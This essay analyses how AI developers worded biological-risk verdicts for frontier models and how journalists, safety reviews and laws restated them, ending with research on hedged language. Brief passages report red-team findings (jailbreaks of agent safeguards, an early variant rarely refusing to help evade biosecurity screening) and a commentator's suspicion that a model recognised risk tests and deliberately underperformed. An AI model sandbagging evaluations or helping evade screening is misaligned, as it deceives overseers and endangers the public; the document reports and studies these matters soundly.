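OpenAI was far less hesitant about those safeguards than about the model. It claimed that with them, "users cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had analysed. Yet elsewhere in the card it acknowledged that someone might find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute had found seven such attacks that worked on early versions of the agent, which OpenAI then fixed. A phrase such as "we expect these safeguards to prevent severe harm" would have matched that evidence better.

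### Retellings of the precaution

Semafor wrote in its headline on the launch that the model "raises bioterror risk". This had some basis, because OpenAI had reported a small improvement in capability. But Semafor's headline presented the improvement as an established increase in danger and left out the stronger safeguards that came with the model. With those safeguards, the risk from the released product could have gone up or down.

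The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, mentioned the precaution but presented it as a response to a risk that OpenAI believed existed. This is closer to the original than Semafor's headline, but it still overstates OpenAI's position, because a company can take a precaution without believing that the danger is real.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used almost the same words for gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5's slower reasoning version, and began the passage with "Similarly to ChatGPT agent". Reusing the wording makes the two verdicts easy to compare, but it would also hide any change, even a large one, in how worried OpenAI was between July and August.

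When the *Wall Street Journal* published its investigation of dangerous ChatGPT conversations in July 2026, other outlets wrote as though OpenAI had classified GPT-5 in private. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had "internally flagged" the model as high-risk. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* also said the model was labelled during internal testing. If they meant the High classification, OpenAI had published it eleven months earlier, on the day of GPT-5's release, in the introduction to the GPT-5 card.

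Business Today kept more of the doubt than its headline suggests. It described the label as "potentially high-risk" and cautioned that the test results did not necessarily mean GPT-5 could create a biological weapon. But it also reported that researchers had *found* that people without advanced training could use the model to get answers about biological hazards. An encyclopaedia can also answer such questions, so this falls far short of meaningful help with making a weapon.

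The Decoder did not specify which of GPT-5's ratings OpenAI downgraded in autumn 2025. A company can withdraw a precautionary classification more easily than a finding, because it doesn't have to disprove a capability it never claimed the model had. But OpenAI continued to treat later models as High in biology, so it had not abandoned the precaution in general.

### From "treat" to "determined"

OpenAI used the firmer verb in the system card it published for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company "determined" that both models "meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry.

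| Date | Model | OpenAI's wording on biology | Claim about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | "decided to treat"; no "definitive evidence" | None; OpenAI assumes that it is High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | Almost the same sentence | None; OpenAI assumes that it is High |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 | "treating" | None; OpenAI assumes that it is High |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | "determined" that they "meet" the threshold | The models are High |

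Unlike "treat", which describes what the company does, "meet" describes the model, so the new verdict, taken literally, means that GPT-6.2 can give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI had avoided claiming this in 2025. "Determined" is less clear, because it can mean either "discovered" or "decided". In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI used it for a judgment when it "determined" that test results for one version of the model were good enough to stand in for another that it had not retested. Under the company's framework, a capability level is also a judgment.

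The wording changed between the GPT-5.6 card and 17 November, but no obvious new evidence explains why. GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower on the tests for High than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI had released in September, and Mowshowitz concluded that, if the results are accurate, there had been "very little progress since GPT-6 Astra". If these results were enough to show that GPT-6.2 met the threshold, GPT-6 Astra should have met it too, so the verdict doesn't show when OpenAI's models first met it.

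OpenAI had broadened its tests since 2025. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for a model aimed at life-science research, lists eight biology tests. Several involve predicting biological results, such as how well a coronavirus can enter cells. These could have strengthened the company's view of what its models know. Going by their titles, though, none of the eight compares novices with and without a model, the comparison that the definition of High requires.

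OpenAI may have become confident as evidence accumulated, which would fit its 2025 argument that small gains add up. Its fixed 2021 baseline makes this more plausible, because by late 2026 a model could exceed that baseline without being more useful than other chatbots of its time. So the verdict is less alarming than it sounds to a reader who assumes the comparison is with today's internet.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI used a single verb for both cybersecurity and biology. It had already concluded that Astra met the Critical level for cybersecurity, so "determined" and "meet" were the natural words for that half of the sentence, and they may have been applied to biology only because the two shared a verb. The stronger wording also changed little for the company, which had been applying its High safeguards in biology for sixteen months. OpenAI does revise such sentences carefully.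 Mowshowitz noticed that on launch day it softened a passage about AI self-improvement, in his paraphrase from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen".

Few readers would have noticed the firmer verb. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI's card "places" both models at High for biology. A company can place a model in a category as a precaution or because it has found that the model belongs there, so "places" would have been equally accurate for ChatGPT agent. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for "admitting" that Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement, but on biology he concentrated on the scores and did not comment on the verb.

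### How OpenAI worded the outside tests

The contents page of the OpenAI card lists the biology tests that OpenAI used to assess High and Critical separately from "additional informational assessments". Judging by the section numbers that Mowshowitz gives, the work of two outside organisations, Sequitur Research and SecureBio, was in the informational group, so it was not among the tests that OpenAI listed as its basis for either level.

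Sequitur asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and check its own results, a project that would take several weeks in reality. The simulation assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility, and nobody steered the model once it had started. Sequitur found large improvements, but in a passage quoted by Turner, OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet have an indicative threshold" for what would constitute "concerning uplift". Without a threshold, readers cannot tell from the size of an improvement whether the model is dangerous.

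"Uplift" is also an odd word for this test. It normally means the difference a model makes to people, and Sequitur's simulation involved no people. The test measured how much the model could do alone, which is closer to the part of OpenAI's Critical definition about working without human intervention. OpenAI was right not to invent a cut-off for a new kind of test, but "concerning autonomy" would have been a more accurate term for what it still had to define.

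Two leading experts in pandemic science tested a version of Astra without safeguards, using the kind of short, open-ended prompts that an attacker without specialised knowledge might try when looking for ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and that it struggled to combine known concepts into new threats.

This is reassuring about what the model produces with little prompting, but much less so about what a skilled person could get out of it. A model can reach Critical by helping an *expert*, who would go beyond minimal prompts. The finding has little bearing on the High verdict, which concerns known threats. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous ideas. That is a good reason, but the public has only the experts' overall verdict and cannot judge how great the reported "weakness"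 was.

SecureBio called a finding about refusals, not capability, its most consequential. With the external filters switched off, an early variant of Astra rarely refused requests to help someone evade screening, the checks meant to stop dangerous orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full public safeguards had refused throughout. The episode did not affect the High verdict, but it probably mattered more to the safety of the released product than a small change in test scores.

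OpenAI's marketing made the model's scientific ability sound more impressive. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called Astra "the best model in the world for scientists" and reported a score 9 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's on a test of scientific work, as well as a new record on another test that includes interpreting real biological data. A reader of the announcement would expect the model to have advanced on the biological risk tests too, but Mowshowitz saw almost no progress there.

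The two sets of tests measure different skills, so both accounts could be right. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra recognised the risk tests and underperformed, which would also explain the gap. OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when someone was testing it. But chance would also often produce a slight drop in scores when two models are about equally good.

If he is right, any argument that Astra is below the Critical threshold for biology would be weaker, because a model can hide an ability by giving worse answers. The finding that Astra meets the High threshold would still stand, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks. Mowshowitz added that he would have been more worried about the biology rating if OpenAI had not already rated the model Critical for cybersecurity.

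### A cybersecurity doubt that OpenAI settled in 25 days

OpenAI resolved a similar doubt about cybersecurity in less than a month, whereas in biology it took at least eleven months to move from "treat" to "meet". In mid-2026 it had stated that the GPT-5.6 models "do not reach" the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 7 August it announced that Astra, then unreleased, had performed well enough in preliminary tests that "we cannot rule out the critical capability level at this time". On 1 September it said that Astra met that level.

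Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as the approach OpenAI had taken in 2025, when its models "began demonstrating advanced biology capabilities". In both cases OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before it had an answer, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. But "demonstrating" suggests more proof than OpenAI had claimed in 2025. "Cannot rule out" also led to different classifications. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High while the question was open, but in August 2026 it stressed that it had *not* yet classified Astra as Critical.

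The definition of Critical makes the cybersecurity question easier to test. A model meets it if it can independently find unknown flaws in secure software, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Testers don't need novices or a comparison group, because they are measuring what the model can do by itself. They can also test the real task by having the model attack a copy of a computer system, whereas a good written plan for growing a virus doesn't show that someone could grow the virus by following it.

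Such tests are also quick to repeat. For ChatGPT agent in 2025, OpenAI ran more than 100 hacking challenges 16 times each. It also simulated the network of a small online retailer and ran 30 attempts in each of three set-ups. A computer could score much of the work, because the model either obtained the protected data or didn't. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks and still produced no clear result.

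Cybersecurity verdicts still require judgment about which targets count as well protected. OpenAI's speed also depended on Astra succeeding. One successful attack can show that a model has the ability, but after many failures it would still be unclear whether better prompting or tools might have brought it out. If Astra had kept failing, OpenAI could have kept writing "cannot rule out" for much longer.

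The autonomous part of the Critical definition in biology could in principle allow a similar test, because it also concerns what a model can do without people. For now, Sequitur's simulation is the nearest equivalent. Success in simulation would not show whether the model could do the same with real equipment and living material, and letting it make a real pathogen to find out would be unsafe.

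## How policymakers and scientific reviews restated the verdicts

Scientific reviews written for governments have repeated the developers' verdicts since 2025, usually in a sentence or two without the test results. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. A panel with members from 30 countries advises on its content.

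The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that language models could produce instructions for making pathogens and toxins that surpassed plans by experts with doctorates, but that the models' "practical utility for novices remains uncertain". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said that several developers had released models with additional safeguards "after being unable to rule out the possibility" that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

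The two statements describe similar states of knowledge, because if it is uncertain whether a model would help novices, nobody can rule out that it would. But because the 2025 wording emphasizes doubt about the danger and the 2026 wording emphasizes doubt about safety, someone comparing the editions could conclude that scientists had become much more worried, though part of the difference is phrasing. The 2026 sentence also reports what companies did, not what researchers had learned about novices. Readers could easily take it for another measured advance, since it appears in a list of the year's changes alongside gold-medal scores in mathematics and more frequent reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

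### From three verdicts to one

The reviewers published two shorter updates between the two editions. The October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), described the verdicts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind separately.

They wrote that Anthropic was "unable to determine" that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its thresholds, but could not rule out that further testing would show that it had. This wording preserves the uncertainty about whether the model had crossed them. But it also makes Anthropic sound as if it had tried and failed to prove that the model had crossed them, when its policy required it to try to prove that the model had not.

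According to the update, OpenAI was "unable to rule out" that GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent could assist novices in creating biological weapons, "despite lacking definitive evidence". OpenAI's verdict contained only the second hedge, though the first is a fair inference from the company's decision to take precautions. The update also dropped "meaningfully", which is a more serious change. OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence that the models could *meaningfully* help a novice. No developer could rule out mere assistance, because even a textbook can assist a novice a little.

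The update's account of Google DeepMind is the most accurate of the three. It reports that the company had determined that the knowledge of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was enough to count as "an early warning sign", which matches the alert threshold in Google's framework. The company had therefore found that the model reached a lower threshold, rather than being unable to rule out that it reached a higher one.

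The reviewers put an asterisk beside any reference that an AI company had published, so readers could see that every reference for the three verdicts came from an AI company. They described the evidence on biological weapons as "limited and contested" and noted a continuing debate over whether current systems would substantially help realistic attackers.

A month later, the November update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) said that three leading developers had strengthened their safeguards because testing "could not rule out the possibility" that people could misuse the models to help create biological weapons. A footnote names the companies, and the sentence cites the October update. The November update keeps the word "precautionary" but leaves out most of the earlier detail, including the novices, OpenAI's lack of definitive evidence and Google's alert threshold. Both updates had the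 same two lead writers, who probably understood the verdicts but needed only one sentence of background for an update about safeguards.

Pooling the verdicts can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the companies rely on similar written tests and share the same main doubt, which is whether good written answers help a beginner in a laboratory. Three companies saying "we cannot rule it out" may therefore add little to one company saying it. Suppose each company's model has a 20% chance of giving novices meaningful help. If the three chances were independent, the probability that at least one model does so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If instead either all three models help novices or none does, the probability stays at 20%.

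The Economist pooled the verdicts again in May 2026, in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all increased "precautionary safety measures" because none could any longer rule out that a model would help someone "with scant scientific background" make a biological weapon. This wording again leaves out how much the model would help. It also implies a less skilled person, since "scant" suggests far less knowledge than the undergraduate science degree that Anthropic's threshold gives as an example of a basic technical background.

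The article did include Anthropic's statement that "our aim is not alarmism", and gave readers more evidence than most retellings. It described the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues as showing "no significant uplift", without mentioning their combined estimate of a modest benefit. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, thought the results should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti, another author, said nobody should dismiss the fact that any novices had managed to make a virus.

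The Economist suggested that if a model shows a big jump in dangerous biological abilities, its developer might be wise to keep it "under lock and key" until researchers know how much uplift it gives. This went further than the three companies, which had released their models with extra safeguards while that question was still open.

### Three strengths of claim in one document

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities for AI safety, drawn up after international meetings in Singapore. More than 100 people contributed to the 2026 edition, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) restated the biology verdicts in three ways:

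- In the section on testing, "some AI developers" have warned that they "have not been able to rule out" harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities.
- At the start of the chapter on risk assessment, multiple developers report that their tests "no longer rule out 'high' biological misuse risks".
- In the chapter on building safer systems, developers "have recently designated" their closed models as "'High' risk" for cyber and biological misuse.

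The claim gets stronger from one version to the next. A company that designates a model as High risk seems to have reached a conclusion about it, rather than merely being unable to rule something out. When the document appeared in July 2026, OpenAI was still only "treating" its models as High in biology.

The word "High" also changes meaning, from a level of capability in OpenAI's framework to a description of risk in the Singapore document. Anthropic and Google do not use the label for their thresholds. A policymaker who did not know this could easily read "'high' biological misuse risks" as an estimate that an attack is likely.

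The chapter's next claim, that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years", adds to that impression. None of the verdicts contained such a forecast, and this one is almost impossible to prove wrong because it gives no probability or end date.

The 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) had no comparable sentence about developers in its section on dangerous capabilities. It said more generally that "current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". The difference is partly due to timing, since the 2025 meeting took place on 26 April, almost a month before Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out the risk from Claude Opus 4.

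The 2026 edition repeats the general point almost word for word, a few lines after the new sentence about developers. But if tests cannot rule out any given capability, then "cannot rule out" is true of every model, and readers learn nothing about a particular model from it. Anthropic avoided this problem in May 2025 by ruling the risk out for Claude Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, so readers could learn something about Opus 4 from the phrase. None of the restatements described here include that contrast.

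The Singapore document also reuses "on the cusp" to describe companies about to release similarly capable models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. The verdict matters more for these models because users can remove their safeguards. A company can treat a closed model as dangerous and add filters, but the only real precaution with an open model is to withhold it.

In August 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release the weights of its model gpt-oss. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological tasks that could help an attacker. They then compared it with o3, which OpenAI had "determined to be below High capability". The modified model was slightly better than o3 on one biology test and worse on all the others. OpenAI therefore relied partly on its verdict on o3 to judge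 gpt-oss, and any mistake in that verdict would carry over to a model that it could not recall after release.

| Document | Whose verdict | What they could not rule out | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 update | OpenAI | Models assisting novices in creating biological weapons | Drops "meaningfully" |
| November 2025 update | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | People misusing models to help create biological weapons | Drops novices and merges three different verdicts |
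| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | "Several developers" | Models assisting novices in developing biological weapons | Restores novices, drops the companies' names |
| The Economist, May 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Models helping people "with scant scientific background" | Lowers the skill of the person helped |
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | "Some" or "multiple" developers | Harmful capabilities, or "high" misuse risks | Turns a capability level into a level of risk |

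### Precautions cited as evidence

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tested models from several countries in July 2025. Its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), cites OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent as High and Anthropic's use of ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It concludes that these decisions suggest risks "are evolving faster than evaluation frameworks can capture".

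The decisions support the part about evaluation, since both companies acted because they could no longer settle the question with their tests. But the decisions were precautions, so they are much weaker evidence that the risks themselves were growing. The laboratory mentioned "precautionary principles" in connection with Anthropic, but it presented OpenAI's decision as a plain classification and did not mention that definitive evidence was lacking. It had tested neither model, so it could not check either decision against its own results.

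In the same list of limitations, the laboratory made older results sound more reassuring than they were. It wrote that a range of models had given "no significant uplift" over the internet, citing OpenAI's GPT-4 study and RAND's trial among others. Those two had found only that the difference was not *statistically* significant.

The laboratory also used "unable to rule out" in its own verdict. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled release. It could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. These models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which their developers had judged to be below their own thresholds. The phrase can therefore refer to a much lower threshold than the ones developers use.

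Unlike the companies' thresholds, the laboratory's yellow lines are numerical. It set the line for fixing faulty laboratory procedures at 41.3%, the average of the experts' error rates on two tests (61.6% and 21%). A model that makes fewer errors than this crosses the line. o4-mini's error rate averaged about 45%, and the laboratory thought the leading models might already cross the line with better prompting.

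The laboratory's line for hazardous biological knowledge is harder to interpret because it combines scores on two knowledge tests with how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A developer could bring a model back across the line by training it to refuse more often, without changing what it knows. Most models crossed this line, but the laboratory wrote only that it was "unable to rule out" the yellow zone, which is a weaker statement than the scores alone would suggest. It regarded its lines as preliminary and wanted a more detailed analysis of possible attacks.

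California's expert report on frontier AI policy, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom and published in June 2025, quoted OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. The quotation kept all of OpenAI's hedges, but the report used it to support the view that evidence of risk had grown, even since the report's own draft in March. OpenAI had repeated the warning in April, in its card for o3 and o4-mini, but had first published it in February, before the draft. The warning was also partly a forecast, which is not evidence that the danger has arrived.

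### The argument over regulation

Supporters of regulation can argue from the verdicts that companies have admitted to a danger, but this overstates the verdicts of 2025. They can also argue that companies cannot tell whether their products are dangerous and should not be the only ones to judge. The hedges in the verdicts do not weaken this second argument, because it does not depend on proof that any model has crossed a threshold.

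Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made a similar case to Axios in September 2026, saying the public needs to know that the most powerful models "are being reviewed for high-end national security risks" (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). At the time, American developers consulted federal officials about such risks voluntarily.

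The same article cites an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Of these, 70% believed AI "meaningfully increases" the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. That figure combines people who think the risk has already increased with people who only expect it to, so it does not show that most of them see a present threat. "Meaningfully" is no better defined here than in the companies' frameworks.

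Critics accuse developers of exaggerating. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By regulatory capture he meant promoting rules that would suit the company and hurt smaller competitors. He was attacking Anthropic's warnings in general, not a particular biology verdict.

The companies have an interest in how governments see the danger, but that interest could lead them to overstate or understate it. A frightening verdict can make a product look powerful and can encourage rules that large firms find easier to meet. It also obliges the company to build safeguards that annoy legitimate users, and Ho and Berg had warned that this gives companies a reason to test too little. Self-interest is therefore a good reason for outside checks, but it doesn't show whether a given verdict is too high or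 too low.

Anthropic has sometimes warned against reading too much into its evidence. In September 2026 it disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company thought the cases showed that researchers linked to hostile states routinely got around its access controls. Bettelheim and Owens quote its caution that they were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

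Other sceptics doubt the threat without questioning the companies' motives. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed people from cold war weapons programmes, told The Economist that users who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. If she is right, a model could score well on expert questions and still give little help to the novices described in the companies' thresholds. Her objection is weaker if the model rarely makes mistakes or the user has enough training to notice them.

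In *Artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, Stanford microbiologist David Relman said there was no scientific consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology, but that scientists and policymakers were "unprepared" for threats. These views are consistent, since preparing for a pandemic is worthwhile even if nobody can say how likely AI is to cause one.

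Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, pointed out in the same article that "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon", so the most direct test will not settle the disagreement. Anyone who insists on definitive evidence before regulating is asking for something that no developer or government can safely produce.

### How the laws define the danger

Legislators in California and New York and the drafters of the European Union's code of practice had to decide how much a model must contribute to a disaster, and how likely that must be, before a developer has duties, but they didn't set a number for either.

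| Text | The model's contribution | The harm | The likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2025) | "Materially contribute", for example through "expert-level assistance" with a weapon | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| New York, RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | "Caused or materially enabled" | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable risk" |
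| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, with no minimum size | The developer must judge the risk acceptable, after allowing a safety margin |

The two American texts are precise about the size of the disaster but vague about everything before it. They use "materially" where the companies' frameworks use "meaningful" and "significantly". Courts give such words meaning case by case. That works reasonably well when there are many cases, but here it would require a series of biological attacks.

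SB 53 does contain a baseline. It excludes risk from information already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the general kind of model that underlies chatbots. An answer that another company's chatbot would also give can therefore still count. This resembles OpenAI's fixed comparison with the tools of 2021. But the exclusion covers only information, so it is unclear whether it applies when a model gathers scattered public facts, corrects a user's mistakes and explains what to do next, which is the kind of help the companies worry about most.

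"Expert-level assistance" also differs from the companies' thresholds because it describes the quality of the help, while OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 describe the person who receives it. A model could give expert-level answers to a novice who still fails in the laboratory, or help a novice a great deal with advice that wouldn't impress an expert.

The New York bill came closest to defining contribution. When another person carries out the attack, the developer has contributed only if its activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm and the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable. "Substantial factor" is an established test in American law, but it applies to harm that has already happened, so it gives a developer little help in deciding before release whether an inconclusive trial is reassuring enough. The governor signed the bill in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators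 on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

The EU code deals most directly with uncertainty. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable levels of risk and to leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests, including the possibility that testers failed to draw out everything a model can do. This is close to a rule-out standard, because weaker evidence requires a wider margin, though the companies choose the levels and the margin themselves. The requirement for measurable levels could be demanding in practice. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed its biological thresholds.

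California's SB 53 also affects how companies word their verdicts. It prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives companies a reason to hedge more, because "we have no definitive evidence" is much harder to disprove than a flat claim that a model is safe. But a true statement can still mislead, and a company that wrote "no definitive evidence" while holding strong evidence of danger might struggle to show that its wording was reasonable.

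## What experiments show about how people read hedged statements

Journalists' and reviewers' accounts of the verdicts are on record, but little is known about how readers understood those accounts. No published experiment appears to have tested how people understand AI safety verdicts, including those on biological weapons. The nearest is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a survey experiment on the wording of AI risk materials. Participants gave their views on AI before and after reading a briefing packet, which either described an AI system in human terms or avoided such language. The researchers did not vary how sure the writer was of the risk.

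Two other studies compared formats for presenting risk information, not ways of wording a hedge. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) gave people either a card or a standard report about an AI system and asked them to write an email about the system, for example recommending for or against its use. *RiskRAG* (2025) had a small group of technical workers compare two kinds of risk report on AI models.

The evidence on how people read hedged statements comes from other fields, mainly climate science, financial forecasting and health news. It suggests which misreadings of a verdict on biological weapons risk are likely, but not how common they are.

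### How far readings of one phrase differ

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has an official scale for probability words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words as the scale defines them. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them altered. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability the IPCC authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values those authors could have meant.

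One group saw only the words. A second could open the official scale at any time. A third saw the IPCC's own numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range there.

| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
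| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the sentence contained no numbers, about half of them took "very unlikely" to mean 33% or more, over three times the IPCC's upper limit. They also disagreed with one another, and a quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

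Double negatives in some of the sentences may have confused people. One sentence, for example, said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would not become more frequent. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, so confusion is probably not the whole explanation.

Access to the official scale helped readers a little. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, but 41% of estimates still fell outside the official range, down from 53%.

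*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) described a much larger test, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people's estimates of what the IPCC's probability words meant were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's news summary of the test, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, reported that 27% of people understood the words as the IPCC did, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers.

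Language also made a difference. *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more. Numbers narrowed such gaps in the larger test, which is relevant to documents written for many governments, such as the International AI Safety Report.

Part of the mismatch comes from the scale itself. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, by Ho, Budescu and colleagues, proposed setting the numerical range for each term according to how people ordinarily use it. According to Budescu's summary, the researchers derived new ranges from Americans' answers and tested them on answers from British and Australian people. About 40% of the estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the IPCC's.

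American intelligence analysts and the IPCC define the same probability terms differently. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. An event with an 85% chance would be "very likely" in an intelligence assessment but only "likely" in an IPCC report.

Not everyone at the IPCC thought its scale needed to change. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, quoted one IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, who said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the current terms and that none had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that they agreed on what the terms meant, because one person can read "likely" as 60% and another as 90%, and both will find the sentence clear. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that everyone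 else gives the words the same meaning.

These findings apply fairly directly to Anthropic's February 2025 forecast of a "substantial probability" that its next model might require ASL-3 safeguards. Readers probably attached very different numbers to that phrase. The comparison with the IPCC is imperfect because "substantial probability" has no official definition, so nobody can say which readers were wrong. Anthropic itself may not have had a number in mind.

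A developer that distrusts any single figure could publish a wide range instead. Readers seem to notice how wide a range is. When Budescu and colleagues printed a narrower range beside "very likely", the typical gap between the lowest and highest values that people thought possible fell from 23 percentage points to 11. A range of 20% to 60% would show readers both roughly how likely the developer thought an outcome was and how little it knew.

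However, a probability range would not clarify an undefined event. Budescu and colleagues give the example of a forecast about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation. People who agree on the probability may still disagree about the forecast because they differ on what "large" means. "Meaningful" help to a novice has the same problem. Two officials could both accept a 40% chance that a model provides it, while one imagines slightly better search results and the other imagines step-by-step teaching of laboratory work.

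### Whether a phrase points towards the danger or away from it

Two phrases can express similar probabilities and still leave different impressions. "There is a chance" draws attention to the event happening, while "it is not certain" draws attention to it not happening. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this property directionality. Their 1999 paper, *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, reports an experiment in which people treated the two kinds of phrase as opposite recommendations, even when the probability was the same. They took a statement that it was "possible" a treatment would help as advice to try it, and a statement that this was "uncertain" as advice against it.

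Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, separated direction from probability in an experiment with 597 people in the UK and Ireland. Participants read an analyst's forecast about whether a share price would rise and rated the likelihood of a rise from 1 to 10. They then read an identical forecast from a second analyst and rated the likelihood again.

When both analysts said there was "a chance" of a rise, participants rated a rise as more likely after the second forecast. When both said a rise was "not completely certain", participants rated it as less likely after the second forecast, even though they thought this phrase conveyed a higher probability (52% on average) than "a chance" did (42%). Repeating a numerical forecast also raised ratings, but by less than repeating a phrase such as "a chance".

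For the biology verdicts, this suggests that "cannot rule out" makes readers think about the danger being real, and "no definitive evidence" makes them think about it being absent. Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4 could then sound more worrying than OpenAI's on ChatGPT agent, even if the two companies were equally unsure. Readers may also take the phrases as advice, with "cannot rule out" encouraging precautions and "no definitive evidence" encouraging them to wait, although OpenAI itself did not wait.

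Some government reviews reported several developers' verdicts together, and repetition may have made readers more worried with each company that could not rule out the danger, even if the extra verdicts added little evidence. If the developers had all written "no definitive evidence", repetition might have reassured readers instead, even though the facts were the same.

But Teigen and colleagues did not include "cannot rule out" in this experiment, and the phrase is harder to classify than the ones they used. It contains two negatives, and some readers may dismiss it as something officials write about almost any risk. The shares were also a simpler subject. Everyone can check whether a price rises within the year, whereas a verdict concerns an ability that the model already has or lacks and that nobody can test directly.

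The choice of phrase can also indicate whether a probability has risen or fallen. Teigen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on weather forecasts, where people more often called a 30% chance of rain "unlikely" if it had fallen from 50% than if it had risen from 10%. After a rise, people found "a small chance" more suitable. Developers may choose their words in the same way. Anthropic adopted "cannot rule out" for Opus 4 after ruling the risk out for every earlier model, so a reader would have been right to take the phrase as a sign of growing concern.

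### When "not significant" becomes "no effect"

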